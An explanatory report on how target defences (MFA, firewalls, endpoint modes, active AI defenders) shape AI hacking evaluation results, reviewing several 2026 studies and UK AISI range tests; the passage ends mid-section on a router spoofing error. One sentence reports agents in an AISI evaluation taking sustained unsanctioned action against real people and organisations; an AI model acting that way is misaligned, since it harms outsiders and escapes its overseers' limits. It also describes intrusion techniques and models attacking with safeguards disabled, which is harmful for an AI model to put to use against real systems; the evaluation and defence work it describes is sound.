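# Reporting the Defences in Place When AI Hacking Ability Is Tested

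## What is a defensive configuration, and why does a hacking result depend on it?

AI developers and government institutes measure how well AI models can hack by having them attack computers and networks set up for the purpose. How far a model gets depends partly on its skill and partly on the target's defences. The defensive configuration is the target's full set of security controls, with the settings and mode of each. A control is any measure that prevents, slows or detects an attack, such as a firewall or a login that requires a code from a phone as well as a password.

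Identity controls determine who can log in and with what rights. The best known is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Others lock an account after repeated wrong guesses or give administrators separate, better protected accounts. Perimeter controls limit what a visitor can reach from outside a network or from another zone within it. They include firewalls, virtual private networks (VPNs, encrypted tunnels for remote staff) and web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website. Bot controls slow or block automated visitors with rate limits, CAPTCHA puzzles and checks on devices or internet addresses. Endpoint controls run on individual machines and stop or flag malicious programs. Monitoring collects the logs and alerts from everything else so that someone can investigate them.

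### The stages of an intrusion

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyberattack as a sequence of steps. The attacker looks for targets and weaknesses, exploits a weakness, maintains access and then carries out an objective, such as stealing data or destroying systems. Each defensive control acts on only some of these steps.

Real attackers first need initial access, and they mostly get it in a few familiar ways. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) review of September 2025 to August 2026 began with exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. ITPro gives neither the number of incidents behind the percentage nor the share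 of each route, and the figure covers only cases that came to the NCSC's attention, not all attacks. Still, it fits the NCSC's broader conclusion from the 337 incidents it supported that year, summarised in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses.

All four routes run through a login page or the network's edge. A public-facing application is a program that anyone on the internet can reach. A firewall or VPN can block that access, and if the application has to stay public, a web application firewall may catch the malicious request. Phishing tricks an employee into giving up a password or running a program. MFA makes a stolen password much less useful, although some attackers relay the second code in real time. Passkeys, which are cryptographic logins tied to the genuine site, prevent this. Misuse of a valid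 account can begin with a breach at another website. If an employee reused their work password there, attackers can try it on the work account, as NCSC New Zealand's *Latest report highlights the importance of keeping your personal and work life* warns. Remote services, such as remote desktop connections, are protected by both perimeter and identity controls.

The security company Sophos (2026) reports that identity-related attacks were the root cause of 67% of the incidents its teams investigated in the previous year, though its figures come from its own casework. Brute force, or repeated password guessing, accounted for 15.6% of initial access, close to the 16% from exploiting software flaws. Account lockout and rate limits are designed to stop such guessing. A test against a server with neither control can show that an AI agent will keep guessing all night, but it provides little evidence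 of how the agent would perform against a server with both.

Once inside, the attacker usually controls one ordinary machine and wants to control more. *Lifecycle of a ransomware attack*, a guide from New Zealand's computer emergency response team (CERT NZ), describes what the attacker tends to do next: install software for sending commands to the machine, map the network, and look for a way to gain the rights of a domain administrator, who controls the whole organisation's accounts and computers. Application allowlisting, an endpoint control that lets only approved programs run, can stop the attack at this stage.

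Attackers can use stolen credentials to continue an attack. Windows machines keep traces of recent logins in memory, and Microsoft describes how attackers extract passwords, password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) and Kerberos tickets (temporary proofs that a user has logged in) from it. In many Windows setups, an attacker can log in as a user with the hash alone, without the password. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps such secrets in an isolated part of memory, so the success of this old and well-documented technique can depend on whether the test machine uses it.

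The attacker uses the new credentials to move to other machines, often with the same tools that administrators use, which makes the activity harder to notice. At this point, the kinds of controls used at the perimeter matter inside the network too. One is segmentation, which the NCSC's *Network security fundamentals* describes as breaking a network into smaller ones and controlling the traffic between them. CERT NZ recommends combining segmentation with identity controls, so that administrators use separate accounts on separate computers, in a segment that ordinary workstations cannot reach. MFA on administrative consoles adds a barrier even against an attacker who has the right password.

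Attackers usually need the most privileged accounts to reach their objective. Sophos found that they took 3.4 hours from entry to reach the server that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts. They released 88% of ransomware payloads outside business hours. Defenders therefore have little time to act on what monitoring detects, and someone has to be on duty at night and on weekends to do so.

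### Absent, alert-only and enforcing

The same security product can run in different modes, so a list of installed products does not show what the attacker faced. A control is absent if it is not installed or is switched off, alert-only if it records an attack without stopping it, and enforcing if it can block the attack. One product can mix modes, for example by blocking known malware but only flagging odd behaviour.

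Test results are hardest to interpret when defences run in alert-only mode. According to CERT NZ, the value of alerts depends on people following them up, and the sudden disabling of endpoint protection is one event that deserves urgent investigation. In a test with no active defenders (people or automated systems that investigate alerts and respond during the attack), an alert-only control cannot change the outcome, though evaluators can still count how many alerts the model set off and how early. If a report states only that "the network ran endpoint detection", readers can't tell whether the software blocked the attacker's tools or just logged them with no one checking the logs.

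"Enforcing" describes what a control can do, not how well it does it. A firewall with one carelessly written rule is still enforcing, so the defensive configuration includes a control's settings as well as its mode.

### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and starting positions

Much of the testing of AI hacking ability uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must break a program or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text, the flag. These tasks are cheap to run and easy to score. A typical task isolates one skill and has few defences beyond the puzzle itself. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that most evaluations tested isolated skills rather than a full attack, and that success at analysing source code did not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see.

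A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for attack and defence tests. Armed forces and companies trained people on ranges long before anyone put a language model in one, and those human exercises show what a fully staffed range looks like. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, in which some 1,800 soldiers and civilians spent seven days protecting simulated national systems from a red team, the exercise's own attackers. One of the two Irish teams lost its virtual energy grid for 10 or 15 minutes before regaining control. If nobody had been defending the range, the test would have recorded only that the attack succeeded.

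Test ranges for AI models have often had no defenders. Zero Energy, the hardest range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported on by December 2026, ran automated endpoint protection but had no security operations centre and no human or AI response to incidents, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The evaluators had also turned off Credential Guard because it worked badly with the virtual machines. Help Net Security calls the network hardened, and the description fits it better than most test networks because it had encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. But "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so readers still need to know which controls were on.

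The starting position is the network access, credentials and information that the model has when a run begins. If the attacker starts inside the network, the test is called an assumed breach, and it does not measure initial access. Human testers choose this design because breaking in can take weeks of waiting for one employee to click on a link, and many organisations would rather learn what happens after the click. A test can also become an assumed breach by accident. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise".

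The four routes behind 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC figure are all ways of getting in, so a test that starts inside skips the controls that guard them. A range without MFA still resembles many real victims, since Sophos found no MFA in 59% of its cases, but leaving out MFA changes which organisations the result applies to.

### The target's defences and the model's safeguards

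Evaluators often report that they ran a test with "safeguards off", which refers to safeguards on the AI model. These are the developer's own measures against misuse and are not part of the network under attack. They include training that makes the model refuse certain requests, classifiers (separate programs that detect malicious use) and limits on who gets access. Bengio and colleagues also describe developers blocking accounts linked to known malicious actors.

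A model's safeguards and a network's defences are easy to confuse, because "safeguards", "protections" and "defences" mean much the same in ordinary English. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and describes the range as having stronger security controls than AISI's earlier one. A reader could take the first statement to mean that the range's defences were disabled, or take the second to mean that any customer could get the same performance from the public product.

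Testers have a good reason to switch the safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack, they cannot tell whether it could have succeeded, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals or use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the developer's oversight. However, a result obtained without safeguards may overstate what an ordinary user could do with the released product. Missing controls on the target separately cause the result to overstate what the model could do against a better defended organisation. Turning the safeguards back on would correct only the first error, so a report has to describe the defences on the model and on the target separately.

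### From test result to threshold decision

A test result first becomes a published claim in a developer's system card (the document that accompanies a new model), an institute's report or a research paper, and the press shortens that claim further. The developer then uses the result to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards under the developer's safety framework.

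Details of the defences can get lost at either step. Mathur's article describes the starting position carefully, but it calls Zero Energy an attack on "a small, weakly defended company network", which is AISI's description of its earlier, easier range. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, tried to prevent the opposite error. He wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports.

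Developers cannot always wait for better evidence before deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each applied stronger safeguards to new models because of biological and chemical risks, without definitive evidence that the models had reached the relevant level. Anthropic did so because it could not rule this out. A hacking test with defensive controls missing can leave a developer with similar uncertainty about whether a model has reached a threshold.

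Human testers know how much the target matters. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in which security hurdles led to sharply different outcomes. Less obviously, the target also matters when the outcomes match. Suppose a model attacks two invented company networks, ten times each.

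| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Inside, with an employee's password | Outside, with no credentials |
| Identity controls | Absent | MFA and account lockout, enforcing |
| Perimeter controls | Absent between zones | Firewalls and web application firewall, enforcing |
| Bot controls | Absent | Rate limits, enforcing |
| Endpoint protection | Alert-only | Enforcing |
| Active defenders | None | None |
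| Runs that reached the objective | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

"The model compromised a company network in 80% of runs" is true of both networks. On network B, the model found its own way in and got past working controls at every stage. On network A, it started with a foothold, so the 80% measures only the rest of the attack. If *p* is the chance of getting that first foothold and *q* is the chance of reaching the objective from there, the chance of the whole attack succeeding is *p* × *q*, and the network A result estimates only *q*. With *q* at 0.8, the whole attack has a 4% chance of success if *p* is 0.05 and a 72% chance if *p* is 0.9. Enforcing controls inside the network would probably lower *q* as well.

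A figure of 4% would not be reassuring in itself either, since an attacker who could cheaply try a thousand such companies would expect to break into about forty. The result on network A is also no evidence that the model would have failed on network B, because nobody tested it there.

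## How much do defences change what AI attackers achieve in tests?

The direct way to measure a defence's effect is to run the same model against the same network with and without it. Several studies from 2026 did this or came close. Others built defences into the target but had no undefended version for comparison.

### The same network with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks, first alone and then against an AI agent that defended them. On the two most realistic networks, the attacker started with a computer connected to the range and the addresses of the systems at the network's edge. It had no map of the network and no passwords for the targets. The defender had both, plus the monitoring system's alerts, and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

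One of these networks modelled a technology company. The other, a military exercise, modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender was either Opus 4.6 again or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own hardware.

| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 5h 04m | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None | 4h 11m | 11 of 13 |
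| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12h 09m | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4h 45m | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4h 10m | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11h 24m | 8 of 15 |
| Military | None | 10h 05m | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22h 18m | 16, including some beyond the original 15 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6h 53m | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4h 39m | 0 of 15 |

In the military scenario, the attacker took over the undefended network in a session of more than 22 hours, but took no machines when either model was defending. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of the undefended sessions. One table lists the four shown above, while a note to another gives about 48 hours over five sessions and lists the session of 11 hours 24 minutes as the best single one, with only the healthcare provider compromised. The four sessions add up to 47 hours 57 minutes, so the 48 hours is probably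 their sum, and the attacker may have carried what it learned from one session into the next. If so, the 22-hour session was the end of a longer campaign, and an attacker starting afresh against a defended network would have faced a harder task even before the defender did anything.

The sessions also differed in length. The defended runs ended after about seven and five hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. The attacker controlled three machines after its first undefended session, which lasted a little over four hours. At similar durations, the gap is therefore three machines against none, rather than 16 against none.

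Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure in the alias2-mini run mainly to strong passwords, login rate limits and other controls already in the network, because alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and was watching the wrong part of the network. Presumably the same controls were there in the undefended sessions, which would make this close to an undefended run. The attacker still took nothing in more than four and a half hours, so some of the gap between defended and undefended sessions may come from session length and luck. There is stronger evidence that the Opus 4.6 defender made a difference. That defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker made no headway in the remaining six hours.

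In the enterprise scenario, the attacker won against both defenders. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker needed about three times as long as in its best undefended session and ended with six machines instead of 11. The drop in machines is weak evidence that the defence helped, since the other undefended session also ended at six, after some workstations crashed. The longer time is stronger evidence, because both undefended sessions were far shorter.

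The attacker did as well against alias2-mini as it did with no defender, even though alias2-mini noticed the intrusion after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours when Opus 4.6 was defending. alias2-mini then responded poorly, never changing the network's passwords and locking itself out after four hours.

The study also included simpler networks, where the attacker collected flags in hour-long sessions. On a network of six machines, it took all six flags with no defender, four when a defender protected a single machine, and none when defenders covered every machine. On a network of 30 machines, it took 20 flags with no defender, 18 to 21 with one machine defended, and none with all of them defended. But the defenders on the larger network kept the attacker from taking any flags by making every server unreachable. A company that did this would also halt its own business, which the flag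 count doesn't measure.

The samples are very small, with only one run for each defended condition on the enterprise and military networks. An attacker that would beat a given defender four times out of five would still lose a single run a fifth of the time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call for repeated runs. They also think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks, because the attacker made much more noise than it was instructed to.

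Several authors also have a commercial interest, because they work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the enterprise and military networks and sells such exercises. The paper declares no competing interests, yet both companies would benefit from its main conclusions, that static ranges are becoming too easy and that AI defenders can make them hard again. Its summary also gives attacker success with defenders present as 0–55%, which leaves out alias2-mini's defeat in the enterprise scenario and the runs in which only one machine had a defender. These problems don't make the logged outcomes wrong, but the outcomes are more useful as ten case histories than as an estimate of how much a defender helps.

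### Web application firewalls

An earlier study, *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tested models against a single perimeter control, the web application firewall. In three of its challenges, a known vulnerability sat behind an up-to-date firewall, a different product each time. Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, had up to five attempts at each of these challenges, and none succeeded. Without a firewall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven, solved seven of 17 single-vulnerability challenges.

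With only three challenges, a model that solves 41% of challenges would miss all three about one time in five, even without a firewall. All seven models are much less likely to miss all three by chance, so either the firewalls made a difference or the vulnerabilities behind them were harder. The category scores can't distinguish between these explanations because each category contains different challenges.

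The paper concluded in October 2025 that current models could not get past such defences, which is probably no longer true. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 report from the same laboratory in Shanghai, gives results for ten newer models on an expanded version of the benchmark. In its table, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 each solved one of the three firewall challenges, but according to the text, every model failed all three.

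The overall scores support the table over the sentence that contradicts it. The firewall challenges count for 20% of a model's score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's published total of 0.335 is correct only if its success on them is included. Otherwise the total would be about 0.27. The contradictory sentence may be left over from the earlier version.

The result went from no successes to a few in about four months. Better agent software does not explain the change, since the newer test used a framework that had done worse than the original test's framework when both ran the same model. The models in the newer test are now about a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do against a firewall.

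### Larger samples

The largest paired comparison covers protections built into software, not identity, perimeter or bot controls. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each agent received an input that triggered a flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working attack. The researchers first switched off standard protections, such as sandboxes and the random placement of a program's code and data in memory, then repeated each successful task with the protections on.

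With the protections on, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, went from 157 successful attacks to 45. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 120 to 21, and its older GPT-5.4 from 54 to three. The other four models fell from a combined 38 to zero. The protections' effect was probably somewhat smaller than these declines, because agents do not always succeed again at a task they have solved once, so a rerun with the protections still off would also have lost some successes.

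The main *ExploitGym* runs had the models' safeguards off. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88% of cases. In the rest, the agent made no progress towards an attack.

The largest experiment on detection is *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It tested four attack programs, each using Claude Opus 4.7, against three strengths of AI defender in five Windows server scenarios. It ran each combination 20 times, for 1,200 runs in all. The attacker could run commands on the target from the start (an assumed breach). The weakest defender read cluttered logs and had no detection rules. The middle one had clean logs and four rules, and the strongest also knew the attacker's usual techniques.

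| Attack program | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 100 runs, so the decline is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear what the decline measures, because the defender was alert-only and never blocked anything. After each round, another AI agent judged whether the defender had presented convincing evidence of the attack. If so, the attacker's gains from that round were voided, which means the scoring treated every convincing alert as a successful block.

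The test also had no run without a defender, although the weakest defender caught so little that its run was close to one. Zheng and Zhu designed both the test and the program that performed best in it.

### Tests with defences but no comparison

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more varied target, with 15 real web applications and eight networks containing 156 machines. Most of the machines are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some of the networks have antivirus software that blocks common attack tools, or honeypots, which are fake services that reveal an intruder. In selected networks, an AI agent defends by reacting to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

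GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, completing 31.7% of the network tasks on average over three attempts when given only the address of an entry point. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15%. Agents sometimes recovered after antivirus software removed their files, but they kept setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs.

The 31.7% cannot show how much any defence contributed, because no network appears both with and without its defences. Comparing the defended networks with the rest would not isolate the effect either, since the networks also differ in size, layout and the skills they require. *AgentCyberRange* leaves out phishing, social engineering, attacks on Windows domains and abuse of cloud identities, among other things. Many real intrusions depend on these methods, and identity controls matter most against them. A high score on the benchmark would therefore be weak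 evidence that an AI could break into a company whose main protection is strong login security.

### The case for active defenders

The research organisation RAND drew on undefended tests to reach its view of defended ones. In an earlier RAND study, people had up to eight hours to solve capture-the-flag tasks with the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant help, and almost nobody, even with a technical background, solved the harder tasks.

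In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when processes stalled.

RAND's researchers ran the retest themselves, so the conclusion about novices is an inference, but a reasonable one given how little the prompts contained. Some of the times and costs may be too low, because one model used progress that another had already made on the target. The bigger limit is that the targets were passive, so the finding applies to a novice attacking a vulnerable system that nobody is watching. Many such systems exist, and tests without defenders are still useful for estimating the danger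 to them.

Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Passive tasks are close to saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly all of them and scores no longer distinguish between models. AI may also be helping defenders, which a test with only an attacker cannot measure. Even AISI's Zero Energy had nobody responding to alerts.

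RAND acknowledges that such tests cost more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, for example, using Opus 4.6 as the defender tripled the time the attacker needed in the enterprise network, while using alias2-mini made no measurable difference. "Tested against active defenders" would be true of both runs, so a report on a defended test has to describe the defender as carefully as the attacker, including the defender's access, its head start and what it was allowed to do.

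### Why no single discount works

The paired results do not give a developer that has only an undefended result a standard percentage for marking it down to estimate how the model would do against a well defended company. The last column of the table below gives the attacker's success with more defences as a share of its success with fewer.

| Attacker | Change in defences | Success before and after | Share left |
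|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, *ExploitGym* | Software protections off, then on | 157, then 45 attacks | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, *ExploitGym* | Software protections off, then on | 54, then 3 attacks | 6% |
| Opus 4.7 in the ZERO-APT program | Weakest, then strongest defender | 94%, then 52% of runs | 55% |
| Opus 4.7 in the Aurora program | Weakest, then strongest defender | 84%, then 0% of runs | 0% |
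| Opus 4.6, enterprise network | No defender, then alias2-mini | 11, then 11 machines | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, military network | No defender, then Opus 4.6 | 16, then 0 machines | 0% |

The units differ, and the last two rows rest on single defended runs, so an average of the column would be meaningless. Differences between studies explain only part of the spread. *ExploitGym* used the same method and protections for every model, and the more capable models kept a larger share of their successes. Applying GPT-5.4's 6% survival rate to Mythos Preview would have predicted about nine surviving attacks, but 45 survived. A discount measured on one generation of models may be badly out of date for the next.

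The effect of a defence also depends on the kind of target. Turning protections on left Mythos Preview with 45% of its browser attacks and 25% of its kernel attacks, while GPT-5.5 was left with 11% and 36%. Some of these counts are small, as Mythos Preview had only 12 kernel attacks without protections, but the results don't support treating a protection's strength as fixed. The scenario matters even when the model, attack program and defender stay the same. Against its strongest defender, the ZERO-APT program succeeded in 14 of 20 runs in one scenario and six of 20 in another.

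In almost all of these comparisons, attackers had less success against stronger defences. A report can therefore fairly warn readers that a result from an undefended test is likely to be too high as an estimate for a defended network. But reducing that result by a made-up percentage would make the estimate look more precise than any test supports.

The evidence is most limited for identity and bot controls, because none of these studies switched MFA, account lockout or CAPTCHAs on and off while keeping everything else the same. A developer that wants to know how MFA would change its model's result has to rerun the test with MFA on.

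## What have the UK AI Security Institute's network tests disclosed?

During 2026, AISI published results from three cyber ranges. In March it reported on seven models' attempts at two of them, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and in December it reported on the third, Zero Energy. Both the models and the networks changed greatly between these reports, so the success rates do not form a single series. AISI's disclosures also became more detailed. In April it named broad kinds of defence that its ranges lacked. By December it was listing individual controls, explaining why it had switched one of them off, and disclosing a mistake in the network that had helped the models.

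### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company, from a first look around the network to full control of it. The network has four subnets, or separate sections, and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Specialists call such systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from information technology (IT), which includes office computers and servers.

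Experts built both ranges by planting a chain of vulnerabilities in each network, so that completing one step makes the next possible. This lets evaluators measure partial progress, since a model that stops at step 15 has shown more ability than one that stops at step three, even though neither took over the network.

But a planted route guarantees that the objective can be reached, which may not be true of a real company. The route also determines which controls matter. If a firewall protects a section outside the route, the model can complete the attack without encountering it. A report that listed this firewall among the range's defences would wrongly imply that the model had got past it.

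Both attacks start with the model already inside the network, so it doesn't have to phish an employee or break through the network's edge. These ranges therefore estimate only *q*, the chance of reaching the objective from a foothold.

AISI also states that the ranges had no active defenders, defensive tooling or penalties for setting off alerts. A noisy attack therefore scored as well as a silent one, whereas in the ZERO-APT experiment a convincing alert cancelled the attacker's gains. A model's score on AISI's ranges does not show whether it could have succeeded quietly.

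### The Mythos Preview results

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, so for the overall average to be 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway. Mythos Preview did much better on isolated skills, succeeding on 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A long attack is harder partly because the model has to complete every step in turn.

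Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve the results. The score therefore depends on the token limit as well as the network, and a low limit can make a network look better defended than it is.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI explains that the model got stuck on the IT sections of the range, so the failure does not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Disclosing this is useful because readers who saw only "0 completions" might have concluded that industrial systems were safe from the model.

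AISI also disclosed that the ranges had no defenders, defensive tooling or penalties for triggering alerts, and wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. But the April post does not name any control that was running. It gives no information about MFA, account lockout, firewall rules or the credentials the model started with, and refers readers to the March paper for a fuller description of The Last Ones. Someone who read only the post would learn that the network was easy to attack, but not which weaknesses made it so.

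AISI's descriptions of the two ranges don't make clear whether they had any security controls. In April it concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems. In May it described the same ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks". A model that succeeds against a weakly defended network has got past or around some controls, perhaps old or badly configured ones, whereas an undefended network has none. By "undefended", AISI may have meant only that no people were defending the network, which would make both descriptions true.

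The May post also gave results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because the newer version got past the IT sections that had stopped the earlier one. AISI did not report any change to the defences in either case. Both results still come from networks without defenders, where the model started from a foothold.

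AISI recognised that such ranges would soon be too easy to show which of the best models was stronger. In the April post, it said it planned to test models in hardened and defended environments, with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has some of these defences.

### The Zero Energy network

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the objective.

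The network has three Active Directory forests, one for corporate systems, one for management and one for research and development. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts and computers with its own administrators. An attacker who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically gain rights in the research forest, and needs a further weakness to get in, such as a password used in both or a badly configured link between them. The separation is therefore an identity control, which network segmentation can reinforce.

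Besides endpoint protection, Help Net Security lists three protections and makes clear that there were more:

- Single sign-on lets staff reach several services with one login. It gives the company one place to enforce strong authentication, but a stolen session may open every connected service. The term alone does not reveal whether a login requires a second factor.
- A dedicated workstation for privileged administration keeps the most powerful accounts away from machines that staff use for email and browsing. An attacker who takes over an ordinary computer should then find no administrator credentials in its memory.
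- Signed or encrypted internal traffic protects messages between machines. Encryption hides their contents. Signing lets the recipient detect tampering, and stops some attacks in which an intruder passes another user's login on to a different service.

The models started on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools. They had access to the network but no credentials for any of its domains. Their goal was to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. An attacker can often use this hash in place of the password to take administrative control of the domain's Windows systems.

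Help Net Security reports that the models received only this objective. According to Mathur, the models also had no internet access during any run, so they could not search for published attack techniques or download new tools. A real attacker could normally do both. AISI had reason to be cautious. Earlier in the year, it had disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

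### The Zero Energy results

AISI tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 family and one older OpenAI model. The times and costs below are medians, so half the runs were below each figure and half were above.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

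AISI disclosed that it left out a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. Leaving it out is reasonable, and the success rate would be 92% even if the run counted as a failure.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would win all 12 runs about once in 20 tries, so the true rate is probably higher than that. However, all 23 successes came from the same network with the same settings. Repeating the test measures only how much a model's performance varies on that network, so a hundred more runs would not show how the models would do with one more control switched on.

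The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for each run on The Last Ones, so the model's success on a harder network did not depend on a larger budget. The cost figures use OpenAI's public prices, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, but the public version of the model has safeguards that AISI had disabled. The $168 therefore covers only the computation for the part of the attack that AISI tested. It excludes the work of getting into the network and around the safeguards.

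Much of the press coverage led with the fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and also gives the medians. The Jakarta Post gives only the time, just over five hours, as if that were how long the model needed. The median run took almost three times as long. This matters to defenders because an attack of that length, rather than ending the same evening, would last until the next morning, when staff may be back at work.

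Help Net Security reports that, to get through the network, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography, protocol analysis and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

The ranges themselves may be part of the explanation. A model has little need for original research on a network where experts have planted a working route. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is better evidence that the newer models are more capable, because that model also attempted Zero Energy. But the failure does not show how close it came, since a model that gained control of two forests and one that never got past the first login would both score zero.

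The results also don't allow a direct comparison with Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine writes that they show the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This could well be true, but AISI tested Mythos Preview on different networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. When it published the Zero Energy results, AISI had not yet tested other developers' models on that range. The gap between 3 of 10 on one network and 12 of 12 on another therefore reflects differences between the networks as well as the models. Testing Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would allow a comparison on the same network.

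### The router error

AISI had intended the models to break into the network's external hosts (machines reachable from outside) from the Kali machine, then use those hosts to reach the protected systems. A mistake in the range's router let them skip this stage.

Messages on a network carry the sending machine's address, which an attacker can forge, or "spoof". A well-configured router discards messages from outside that carry an inside address. Zero Energy's router let the models spoof connections that seemed to come from within the range. They could then contact the protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that manage the accounts, directly from the Kali machine. According to AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, the models could do this "without first compromising the external hosts".

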